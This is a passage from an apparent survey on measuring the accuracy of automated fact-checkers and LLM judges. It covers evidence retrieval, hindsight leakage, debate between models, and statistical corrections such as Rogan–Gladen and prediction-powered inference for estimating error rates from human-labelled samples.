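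Differences of this size may be noise. When the researchers repeated the plain search on the full collections, the judge changed its verdict on 32 of 293 claims, even though its input was the same for all but one. In a later run under steadier technical conditions, the version that can request another search gained one to four points, still much less than the loss.

With about a hundred claims per dataset, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of roughly ten points or more. The researchers had also used the same 293 claims while developing the system. Only one small model directed the searches, and a larger one might well make better use of extra attempts. The finding that many errors arise after retrieval rests on a count of saved replies, so it is more secure than the finding that better search doesn't help.

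### Abstaining or erring

A checker that reads more evidence also gives more definite verdicts, both right and wrong. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had GPT-4o write news stories from prompts that contained deliberate errors, such as a wrong date for the 2024 Australian Open women's final. They extracted 697 claims from the stories by hand, 165 of them true and 532 false. GPT-4o then judged each claim twice, once from memory and once with up to five search results.

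| GPT-4o's answer | True claims, from memory | True claims, with search | False claims, from memory | False claims, with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right verdict | 143 | 112 | 206 | 381 |
| Wrong verdict | 4 | 24 | 29 | 68 |
| No verdict | 18 | 29 | 297 | 83 |

Search cut the share of claims without a verdict from 45% to 16%. The share of right verdicts, excluding a few based on wrong reasoning, rose from 49% to 69%, and the share of wrong ones rose from 4.7% to 13%. There were 203 fewer abstentions, 144 more right verdicts and 59 more wrong ones. The change is worthwhile if a wrong verdict does less than about 2.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. A journalist who will verify everything anyway would probably accept this trade-off, but a site that prints verdicts under people's names might not.

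The gain came entirely from false claims. On true claims, search reduced GPT-4o's right verdicts from 143 to 112. If abstentions count as rejections, the false acceptance rate *a* rose from 5% to 13% and the false rejection rate *r* from 13% to 32%, so Youden's index J fell from 0.81 to 0.55. If abstentions are left out, J fell from 0.85 to 0.67. Search therefore looks like a large improvement if one wants more answers, but a clear decline if one wants to separate true claims from false ones.

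Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results and 27 to faulty reasoning. In the remaining ten, the search had returned nothing. GPT-4o gave a verdict on 74 of the 114 claims with no results, perhaps because an empty list of results suggests that the claim is false. A checker can avoid such guesses by abstaining when a search returns nothing, and a confidence threshold can filter out some other guesses. GPT-4o is an old model and the stories were full of planted errors, so the exact rates won't apply to current checkers.

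### Models that argue for opposite verdicts

Another way to reduce errors of judgement is to have someone argue against the first answer. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in DebateCV, a system modelled on the sessions in which PolitiFact's staff challenge each other's ratings. Two language models receive the same claim and evidence, one to defend the claim and the other to refute it. After each round, a third model, the moderator, summarises the arguments. It ends the debate once the arguments stop changing, then gives a verdict and a justification.

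One AVeriTeC claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. A single model found sources that mentioned 27 October and labelled the claim "conflicting evidence". In the debate, the model on the refuting side argued that "confirmed" could mean the day she took up her duties. This exposed the ambiguity, and the moderator chose the ordinary meaning and accepted the claim.

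The moderator needed training to do this well. He et al. ran practice debates on 3,068 AVeriTeC claims with known labels. When the moderator was right, they trained it on its own answer. When it was wrong, another model wrote a justification for the correct verdict, and they trained the moderator to prefer that justification to its original answer. They then tested the trained moderator on 500 other claims, with the annotators' evidence, with automatically retrieved evidence and with no evidence.

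| Method | Annotated evidence | Retrieved evidence | No evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One GPT-4o, untrained | 64.2% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o models cooperating, untrained | 75.2% | 57.0% | 40.6% |
| Debate with GPT-4o as moderator, untrained | 75.8% | 57.4% | 41.6% |
| One Llama 3.1, trained | 80.4% | 70.2% | 57.6% |
| Debate with Llama 3.1 as moderator, trained | 83.4% | 72.0% | 65.0% |

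Debate beats a single model in each comparison, but cooperation without assigned sides does almost as well, and training helps more than either. The trained debate system reached 65.0% with no evidence, only seven points below its result with retrieved evidence. Much of its accuracy must therefore come from what the models have memorized or from the mix of labels in the dataset. Better evidence would help more than better arguing, since replacing retrieved evidence with the annotators' own adds 11 points, while debate adds 1.8 over a trained single model on retrieved evidence.

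Without training, debate can make a checker answer "conflicting evidence" too often. An untrained Llama moderator gave this answer wrongly at a rate of 26.2%, compared with 12.6% for the same model working alone. He et al. suspect that the moderator avoids contradicting either side. Both debaters are also told to find an argument, which probably contributes because even one-sided evidence can then look contested. Training reduced the rate to 1.5%.

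A debate cost $0.0211 per claim, 3.4 times as much as the $0.0062 for a prompted single model. At that price, a training run would spend about $21,000 for every million claims it checked. The trained single model is a more relevant comparison, because it came within two points of the debate on retrieved evidence and does not need the extra rounds.

### Outdated evidence and hindsight

Some errors come from evidence that was accurate in a different year. A study by He and colleagues describes a checker that rejected the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas because one source gave 36%, a figure from 2008. The checker had also retrieved a newer source that gave 52%. Dates on the passages would have resolved the conflict. *Implicit Temporal Reasoning for Evidence-Based Fact-Checking* (2023) reports that models predict verdicts better when they can use the timing of claims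 and evidence. Timing also affected which passages the models treated as relevant and whether they classified those passages as supporting or refuting a claim.

Evidence can also be too new. In early 2020, Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, then allowed them again in May 2021, when the idea had begun to receive serious attention. Later evidence helps a reader who wants to know today whether an old claim is true. But a checker working while a claim is still being debated won't have that evidence, so a benchmark that supplies it will overstate how well the checker would do in that situation.

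Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to measure the overstatement on 2,513 AVeriTeC claims. The dataset does not give publication dates for its evidence, so they looked in each page's address and metadata, and found a reliable date for 40% of the evidence. Another 40% had only the date of an archived copy, which may have been made years after the page was published, and the rest had no date. Of the evidence with a reliable date, 19% was newer than the claim.

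A 14-billion-parameter model scored 78.2% with only the evidence that demonstrably predated the claim, and 84.4% with all the evidence. Some of this 6.3-point difference (calculated before rounding) comes from missing evidence rather than hindsight, because more than half of the claims had no evidence with a usable early date and the model had to judge them with none. On the claims that did have such evidence, the difference was 3.1 points. This is an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because the date filter also removes old pages that lack a date.

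Filtering the evidence does not remove information a model memorized in training. Lu and Setiawan gave the same model no evidence and replaced names, places and dates in the claims with placeholders. The share of true claims it accepted fell from 42% to 13%. Its overall accuracy fell by only three points, because it rejected more true and false claims alike, and most of the claims were false. GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all of the claims, did not reject more true claims when the details were replaced. This suggests that the newer model had mostly relied on memorized information about how the stories turned out.

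The popular remedy of restricting a search engine to pages from before a certain date works poorly. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested it on questions about events whose outcomes are now known. Google's filter let through major later information for 71% of 393 questions, and DuckDuckGo's for 81% of 389. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% of the questions with Google and 55% with DuckDuckGo. Some pages had changed since their official date, others displayed links to newer articles, and some had the wrong date. Frozen copies of the web with reliable timestamps would avoid most of these problems.

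### Pages that already contain the verdict

Late evidence sometimes includes a professional fact-check of the claim being tested. A checker that retrieves one can copy its conclusion and score well without verifying anything.

*Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) explains why this happens so easily with false claims. One of its examples is the claim that half a million sharks could die for the COVID-19 vaccine. Before fact-checkers looked into it, no reliable source had any reason to write that vaccine production would not kill sharks. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to a false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. Their article then became the counter-evidence that a search would find.

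Glockner and colleagues studied how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 such claims. In 20 cases the fact-checkers found evidence that contradicted the claim directly. In 49 they had to identify the claim's source and show that it was unreliable or did not justify the claim. An automated checker that searches only for contradicting passages is unlikely to refute those 49 until somebody publishes a fact-check. Even if it finds the source, it has to treat the source's unreliability as grounds for rejecting the claim. The judge in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues did not do this with satirical sites.

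Researchers therefore try to filter out fact-checks. Sahitaj and colleagues excluded well-known American fact-checking sites and any search result containing words such as "debunk", which left 667 of their claims with no evidence. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) blocks more than 150 fact-checking domains and searches only pages that predate the claim. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) points out that blocking the claim's own fact-check is not enough, because other organisations may have checked the same claim and news sites repeat their findings.

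This filtering makes no sense for a checker in everyday use. If a rumour has circulated for years, an existing fact-check is often the best evidence available, and some systems supply published fact-checks on purpose. But a checker that got its benchmark score by copying the conclusions of fact-checks can't do that for a new claim, such as what the mayor said in last night's debate, because nobody has fact-checked it yet.

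## Estimating error rates from a human-checked sample

An automated fact-checker's score on old benchmark claims is a poor predictor of its accuracy on new claims, such as those from a recent debate. To estimate its error rates, people have to label a sample of the kind of claims it will judge and compare their labels with its verdicts. People make mistakes too, but we assume for now that their labels are right.

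### A random sample

Say the checker has judged thousands of claims from council debates. A human checks 200 of them, drawn at random, and finds that 180 are true and 20 are false. The checker wrongly rejected 18 of the true claims and wrongly accepted 4 of the false ones, so r = 18/180 = 10% and a = 4/20 = 20%.

The estimate of a is less precise than the estimate of r because only 20 of the 200 labelled claims are false. The 95% Wilson interval, a range for the true rate that works well with small counts, runs from 6% to 15% for r and from 8% to 42% for a. The checker might therefore let through anywhere from one false claim in twelve to two in five. Even if it had rejected all 20 false claims, the interval for a would reach 16%. Estimating a to within five percentage points would take about 250 false claims, which means labelling about 2,500 randomly chosen claims.

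The human also needs to look for evidence independently of the checker. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured how often AI recommenders suggest products, films or businesses that don't exist in a given catalogue. In the first round of labelling, the annotator saw only the catalogue entries that the matching software under test had retrieved. If the software missed an entry, the annotator couldn't find it either, so the software appeared to miss nothing on the catalogue where it made the most errors. Ravikumar discarded those labels and built a separate search.

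### Sampling by verdict

A random sample contains few rejections when most claims are true, so it is tempting to sample accepted and rejected claims separately. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the checker accepted 830 and rejected 170. Suppose a human labels one in ten of the acceptances and one in two of the rejections:

| Verdict | Labelled | Found true | Found false | Each label stands for | True claims in the full set | False claims in the full set |
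| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 83 | 81 | 2 | 10 claims | 810 | 20 |
| Rejected | 85 | 45 | 40 | 2 claims | 90 | 80 |

The last two columns give the right error rates, a = 20/100 = 20% and r = 90/900 = 10%. Without the reweighting, a would be 2/42, or 5%, and r would be 45/126, or 36%.

Of the 85 labelled rejections, 45 (53%) were true claims. This share of wrong rejections is easy to mistake for the false rejection rate r, which is the share of true claims that are rejected. Most true claims are among the acceptances, so a team that reviews only rejected claims can estimate the 53% but neither a nor r.

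Ravikumar's final sample was of this kind. It contained 201 labelled recommendations, chosen from 1,200 according to whether a language model had judged them to be in the catalogue. In the sample, 64% were actually in the catalogue. Reweighting to the full 1,200 raised the estimate to 79%.

Compared with a random sample of the same size, sampling by verdict as in the table cuts the standard error of r from about 2.4 percentage points to about 1, but slightly raises that of a, from about 10 to 11. The estimate of a depends on the two wrong acceptances the human happened to find, each of which represents ten claims. If the human had found one, the estimate would have been 11%, and with three it would have been 27%. Someone who mainly worries about false claims being accepted should label more acceptances, even though nearly all of them will turn out to be correct.

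### Claims from the same speech

The Wilson interval assumes that claims are drawn independently, but claims from the same speech are not independent because they tend to share a subject, a speaker and often a source. For example, a checker that relies on an outdated table of crime figures may get every claim about crime in that speech wrong.

Suppose the 200 claims come from ten speeches and all four wrong acceptances are in the same one. They are then closer to one independent error than to four. The usual way to account for this is the cluster bootstrap, which draws ten speeches at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the claims from the speeches drawn and recalculates a. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The speech with the four errors is missing from about 35% of these resamples,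 and in each of them a is zero. If the four errors were in four different speeches, fewer than 1% of the resamples would miss them all. The estimate of a is 20% in both cases, but it is much less certain when all the errors are in one speech.

The extra uncertainty from checking related claims varies. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which benchmarks language models on research ideas, has 1,200 comparisons in groups of six that share the same background literature. Resampling whole groups made the intervals 11–27% wider and left the ranking of the models unchanged. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for groups of questions about the same passage could triple the standard error. At that extreme, 200 claims give about as precise an estimate as 22 independent ones.

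*evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that resamples whole clusters in this way. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter version that first draws speeches and then draws claims within each of them. Neither version works well with very few speeches, because ten speeches are a small sample of what speakers say, however many claims they contain. For a fixed number of labels, it is usually better to sample more speeches and take fewer claims from each.

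### From the accepted share to the truth share

Once a and r are known, they can correct a score. The share of claims that a checker accepts, p, has two parts. True claims make up a share θ of the set, and the checker accepts 1 − r of them. False claims make up 1 − θ, and it accepts a of them. So

p = θ(1 − r) + (1 − θ)a = a + (1 − a − r)θ = a + Jθ

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − a)/J

This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the 1,000-claim example, the checker accepts 83%, and (0.83 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.90, which is the actual share of true claims. The formula also works when that share changes. If the same checker accepts 55% of another speaker's claims, the estimated share of true claims is (0.55 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.50.

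In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the estimator to language models that mark other models' answers as correct or incorrect, which is the same problem with "correct" in place of "true". They note that the raw share p is too high when θ is below a/(a + r) and too low when θ is above it. For the example checker, this threshold is two thirds. Uncorrected scores are therefore too high for speakers who are often wrong and too low for those who are usually right, which makes the differences between them look smaller than they are.

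### How uncertain the corrected share is

The correction so far treats a and r as known. They are estimates, and their uncertainty carries over. If n claims have only a verdict, and people have labelled m₀ false claims and m₁ true ones, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / J²

The three terms in the brackets come from the limited number of verdicts, the uncertainty in a, and the uncertainty in r. With 1,000 verdicts and the random sample of 200 labels, the corrected share is 90%, plus or minus 7 percentage points. If a and r were known exactly, the margin would be 3.3 points.

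The margin is only 7 points, even though a could be anything from 8% to 42%, because when 90% of the claims are true, there are few false ones to accept. So a has little effect on the margin, and r accounts for about two thirds of the variance. If only 25% of a speaker's claims are true, the same 200 labels give a margin of 19 points, nearly all of it due to a.

Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labels better when error rates are small. The ratio of false to true claims in the labelled set should be about (1/p − 1) × √(a/r). For the speaker with 25% true claims, that means about 140 false claims and 60 true ones, which would cut the margin from 19 points to 9. Since nobody knows in advance which claims are false, people can label a small pilot set first and then look for more of whichever kind they need, for example among claims that have already been checked.

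Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with a = 30%, r = 10%, 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, run 10,000 times for each of 21 truth shares. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw share almost never did, except near the point where the two kinds of error cancel. Their formula also adds one right and one wrong verdict to each of the two sets of labelled claims, so that a small sample without errors isn't treated as proof that the checker is perfect.

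If the 200 labelled claims are a random sample of the same material, one could ignore the checker and report that 180 of 200 were true. That gives 90% with a margin of 4.2 points, which is better than the 7 points from combining the 200 labels with 1,000 verdicts. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than the labels alone. With unlimited verdicts and equal values of a and r, both have to be below about 15%. Just under that limit, the correction is more precise only when the share of true claims is near 50%, but when both rates are 10%, it is more precise for shares from about 17% to 83%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. For a less accurate checker, the correction is mainly useful when the labels come from elsewhere and one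 set of labels has to serve for many speakers or systems.

### Where the correction breaks down

Dividing by J magnifies every error in p, a and r. The magnification is 1.4 at J = 0.7, 5 at J = 0.2, and 20 at J = 0.05. At J = 0 the checker accepts true and false claims equally often, so the accepted share doesn't depend on the truth share θ and can't be used to estimate it. The estimate of J is also uncertain, and when J could be zero or negative, the corrected value can be almost anything.

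The estimator can also give impossible values. The result is negative if p is below the estimated a, and above 100% if p exceeds 1 − r. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that looked for defects in the work of customer-service agents. On one set it flagged nothing, so the corrected defect rate was zero or less, even though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

Ravikumar ran into the same problem with MovieLens, a film catalogue. Recommenders rarely invent films, and only three of the 43 labelled titles were missing from the catalogue. The judge's raw rates of invented titles for the four recommenders were 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%. After correction, three of the four were below zero.

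The corrected share of invented titles is (1 − p − r)/J, which is negative whenever the judge rejects a smaller share of titles than r. The published error counts imply that the judge wrongly rejected one of 40 existing titles, which puts r at 2.5%, above three of the four raw figures. Ravikumar blames the negative values on the three labels. Those labels do leave a almost unknown, but the values would be negative whatever a is.

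The sampling probably made this worse. Ravikumar sampled by verdict, but the corrected figures for Amazon's toy catalogue match the published counts only if r and a come from the labels without reweighting. Oversampling rejections inflates r, which rose from 10% to 36% in the table above. Proper weights might well have removed the negative values, though an estimate based on one error would still have been very rough. Ravikumar sensibly kept the raw figures as the main result.

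### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the labelled claims only to learn a and r. It ignores something else they contain, namely a direct estimate of the truth share. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, starts from that direct estimate and uses the checker to adjust it:

estimate = share of true claims in the labelled sample + λ × (share accepted among the other claims − share accepted in the labelled sample)

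Suppose the human sample was slightly unlucky. Of 200 random claims, 176 were true, or 88%, and the checker accepted 163 of the 200, or 81.5%. On 1,000 other claims from the same debates it accepted 83%. The sample apparently contained slightly fewer true claims than usual, so the estimate should move up. With a weight λ of 1, it becomes 88 + 1.5 = 89.5%. With a weight of 0.37, which is about the best choice for this checker, it becomes 88.6%. (Rogan–Gladen gives 90.2% on the same data.)

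The checker's bias cancels out because it affects both accepted shares equally. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) states that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the predictions are biased. The weight affects only the variance, and PPI++ is the version that chooses the weight to minimise it.

The next table gives the expected 95% margins, in percentage points, for 200 random labels and 1,000 further verdicts. The first two columns use the checker from the example. The third uses a weak checker with a = r = 40%, so J = 0.2.

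| Method | Example checker, 90% true | Example checker, 50% true | Weak checker, 50% true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 | ±6.9 | ±6.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.0 | ±8.3 | ±37 |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | ±5.1 | ±6.2 | ±9.3 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | ±3.6 | ±5.3 | ±6.8 |

Prediction-powered inference with the best weight does better than the human labels alone in every column, but barely so when the checker is weak. The weight then shrinks towards zero, and the estimate reverts to the one from the human labels. Rogan–Gladen does not revert in this way. A fixed weight of 1 gives the checker too much influence and can be worse than not using it.

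Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this order holds generally for large samples. Whenever J is positive and the checker is imperfect, prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1 has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen. When verdicts are two-way, no other well-behaved method has a smaller variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. Both results assume that the labelled claims are a random sample of the set being scored. In their simulations with 2,000 items, the best weight made intervals 35–55% narrower than a weight of 1, and at J = 0.2 the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those with the best weight.

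They also tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Two language models served as judges, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. They treated only 10% of the votes, 41 to 49 per comparison, as labelled. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27–30 points wide with the best weight, 35–44 with a weight of 1, and 76–96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be useful. But the usual formula for a simple proportion gives intervals only 23–26 points wide from those human votes alone, so these judges don't seem to have added anything.

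*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for estimating in advance what share of the human labels a checker will save. That share equals R², the share of the variation in the human labels that the verdicts explain. For two-way verdicts, R² equals θ(1 − θ)J²/[p(1 − p)]. This comes to 31% for the example checker when 90% of claims are true, 49% when half are true, and 4% for the weak checker. The underlying formulas become unreliable with fewer than 20 labels, and they don't yet cover clustered data, such as several claims from one speech.

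### Using one set of labels for several systems

Prediction-powered inference needs labelled claims from the same speaker or system that it is used to score. Suppose the labels come from a speaker whose claims are 90% true, and the checker accepted 83% of that speaker's claims. The checker then accepts 55% of a second speaker's claims, of which 50% are true, as calculated above. Prediction-powered inference would estimate the second speaker's truth share as 90 − 28 = 62% with a weight of 1, and as 80% with a weight of 0.37. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50% because it takes only a and r from the first speaker. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased when the truth share of the labelled set varied from 25% to 75% and that of the scored set stayed at 50%.

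*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that prediction-powered inference works here only with a weight of 1/J. In the example, that weight is 1.43, which gives 90 − 1.43 × 28 = 50%. However, with this weight the formula is identical to Rogan–Gladen and magnifies errors just as much. The options are therefore to label claims from every system or to accept the magnified errors that come from dividing by J.

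Reusing the labels also assumes that a and r are the same for every system. If a second system's rates are a′ and r′, the corrected share is wrong by

[(a′ − a)(1 − θ) − (r′ − r)θ] / J

If 90% of a system's claims are true, an r of 15% instead of 10% lowers the corrected share by 6 points when J is 0.7 and by 23 points when J is 0.2. A larger calibration set would not reduce this error, because it does not come from sampling.

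Such differences do occur. Ravikumar's judge was wrong on 2% of the labelled film titles, 8% of the local businesses and 22% of the toys, so labels from one catalogue would have given a poor estimate of the error rate in another. Fiedler tested the assumption on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered multiple-choice exam questions. A judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Because the correct answers were known, Fiedler could compare every estimate with the true value. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals, with Mistral Large as the judge.

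| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered, best weight, each model's own labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

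In biology, the judge wrongly rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers but 1% of Qwen's. Applying Qwen's rate to Gemma counts the extra rejections as Gemma's mistakes, and dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 magnifies them. Gemma's corrected accuracy was 24%, but its true accuracy was 77%. The correction made an already wrong comparison between the two models much worse, and the interval for their difference still excluded zero.

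Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval became too wide to be useful because J for Gemma was only 0.09. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overstated the difference. A second judge gave almost the same overestimate on the same split of the questions. Both judges provided so little information that the estimates depended mostly on the human labels, so the labelled third of the questions probably just happened to favour Gemma.

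Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference between the two values with its interval. If that interval excludes zero, as it did in biology, sharing the labels is hard to defend. In mathematics it included zero and the shared correction still failed, so an interval that includes zero is weak evidence that sharing is safe. The test also needs labels from every system, which reduces the amount of labelling that sharing saves. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a comparison with 48 labelled cases per side, in which the interval for the corrected difference included zero. More labels would have narrowed the interval, but the correction would still have relied on the assumption that the error rates from the labelled cases applied to the cases being scored.

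In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied how often two reviewers of the same paper make the same criticism. They used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments matched, because they had 65,704 pairs from 82 papers, far too many to read. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 matching pairs and 91 of the 94 non-matching ones. If "match" counts as accepting, then r = 9/70 = 12.9%, a = 3/94 = 3.2% and J = 0.84.

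| Pairs of comments by | Judged to match | Corrected | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two humans | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0 to 7.7% |
| A human and an AI model | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3 to 9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2 to 25.4% |

The correction nearly halves the figure for human pairs and hardly changes the one for AI pairs. This follows from the formula, because the crossing point a/(a + r) is about 20%. Kim and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling whole papers 10,000 times, drawing new values of a and r each time. The interval for human pairs reaches zero because the estimate of a rests on three errors. The Wilson interval for a runs from 1% to 9%, so the 6% of human pairs that GPT-5.4 judged to match could all be false matches.

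Kim and colleagues report that AI reviewers overlap with each other about six times as often as human reviewers do. That ratio depends heavily on the correction; without it, the ratio is 3.5. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the error rates apply to pairs of two human comments, and the labelled set contained no such pairs.

There is some reason to doubt that the false-match rate, a, is as high as 3.2% for human pairs. A labelled set for Rogan–Gladen doesn't need the right proportion of matching pairs, but its non-matching pairs should be typical. In 27 of the set's 94 non-matching pairs (29%), the two comments made different criticisms of the same part of the paper, and such pairs are presumably the easiest to mistake for matches. Only about 9% of the human pairs that GPT-5.4 judged not to match were of this kind. If most false matches come from such pairs, a is lower than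 3.2% for human pairs, their true overlap is closer to the raw 6%, and the ratio of AI to human overlap is closer to 3.5 than to six. AI reviewers would still overlap with each other considerably more than humans do.

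## When the reference labels are wrong or missing

The last section assumed that the human labels were right. Suppose instead that a checker is wrong on 5% of claims, the reference labels are wrong on 7%, and the two err independently. If there are only two possible labels, the checker and the reference disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 0.05 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.95 = 11.3% of claims. Treating the reference as the truth would therefore make the checker's error rate look more than twice as high as it is, and would make even a perfect checker look wrong on 7% of claims.

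Shared errors have the opposite effect. If checker and reference are both wrong about a claim, they agree, and agreement counts as a success:

disagreement = checker's error rate + reference's error rate − 2 × share of claims on which both are wrong

If the checker is wrong on 5% of claims, the reference is wrong on 7%, and all of the checker's errors are on claims the reference also gets wrong, the two disagree on 7 − 5 = 2% of claims. The checker's measured error rate is then 2% instead of 5%. The measured rate is too low whenever the checker shares more than half of the reference's errors. Shared errors are likely if the annotators had help from a language model, or if the checker and the annotators relied on the same outdated web page.

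Wrong reference labels can distort the measured false acceptance rate *a* much more than overall accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 900 were true, and the checker had a = 20% and r = 10%. A reference that independently mislabels 7% of the claims labels 63 true claims false and 7 false claims true. Of the 156 claims it labels false, 40% are true. The checker accepts about 75 of the 156, most of them correctly, because they are true, so its measured *a* is 48%. Its measured *r* hardly changes, at 10.6%. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't repair this, because with the measured rates it returns the share of claims that the reference labels true, 84.4%, instead of the actual 90%.

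*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about human labels in general: error rates measured against them describe agreement with the annotator. It also shows how to recover the checker's real error rates, but this requires finding out the annotators' own error rates, and the annotators' errors must be independent of the checker's.

### Mislabelled and ambiguous claims

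A 7% error rate in reference labels is realistic. Seo and colleagues looked for mistakes in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. They had four language models judge every example and kept the 40% on which at least one model disagreed with the human label. Three more model judges then discarded cases in which the dissenting model's reasoning was incomplete or illogical. Two of the researchers read each of the remaining 344 examples.

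Of the 344 examples that were reread, the label was wrong in 117, the model was wrong in 68, and 159 were ambiguous. So at least 6.7% of all 1,749 examples were mislabelled and at least 9.1% were ambiguous. The true figures could be higher, since nobody reread the other 1,405. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these percentages to the original benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the examples.

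They then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and ranked nine checkers again. The table shows the five that had originally scored highest. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

| Checker | Original labels | Corrected, without ambiguous examples | Ambiguous examples only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
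| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck, the only specialised fact-checking model of the nine, fell from second to fifth. The method may account for some of that fall, because the researchers reconsidered a label only if a general-purpose language model's verdict differed from it. A wrong label was therefore not corrected if only MiniCheck's verdict differed from it. The same selection helps explain the very low scores in the last column. An example could enter the ambiguous set only if the verdict of at least one of the four screening models differed from its label, and the verdicts of similar models will often differ from it too. Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the ranking, which removes the most obvious part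 of this bias but not all of it.

Mislabelled and ambiguous examples need different treatment. If the annotator missed the right answer, correcting the label is enough. An ambiguous example has two defensible answers. For instance, the document may have 1,000.3 where the statement has 1,000, or only part of a person's name. Some cases depend on background knowledge, such as whether the reader knows that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Choosing one label for an ambiguous example penalises checkers for a reasonable reading, so it is better to accept both answers or report these examples separately.

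Oversights are hard to distinguish from real differences of opinion. The two readers' answers matched on only 52% of the 344 examples at first, and separating the oversights took a second round of review.

### How far fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers also disagree, mostly about half-truths. In 2018, Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker in *Checking how fact-checkers check*. The two rarely examined the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the "half true" and "mostly false" range.

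In the later paper *"Fact-checking" fact-checkers* (2023), Lee, Xiong and colleagues compared verdicts on 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. After they allowed for small differences between ratings, only one pair of verdicts conflicted. This is compatible with Lim's result, because the allowance removes the kind of disagreement that Lim found. Both studies cover only claims that two organisations thought worth checking, and the second organisation could read the first one's article before deciding. Two people who independently label every factual sentence in a debate would probably agree less.

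These small differences matter when someone reduces the ratings to accept or reject, because two fact-checkers whose ratings are one step apart can end up with opposite labels.

Language models show the same pattern. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by a fact-checking platform, had five leading models with web search rate 997 user-submitted claims on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". When a majority chose one of the two extremes, all five models agreed about half the time, compared with about one time in ten when a majority chose one of the three middle ratings.

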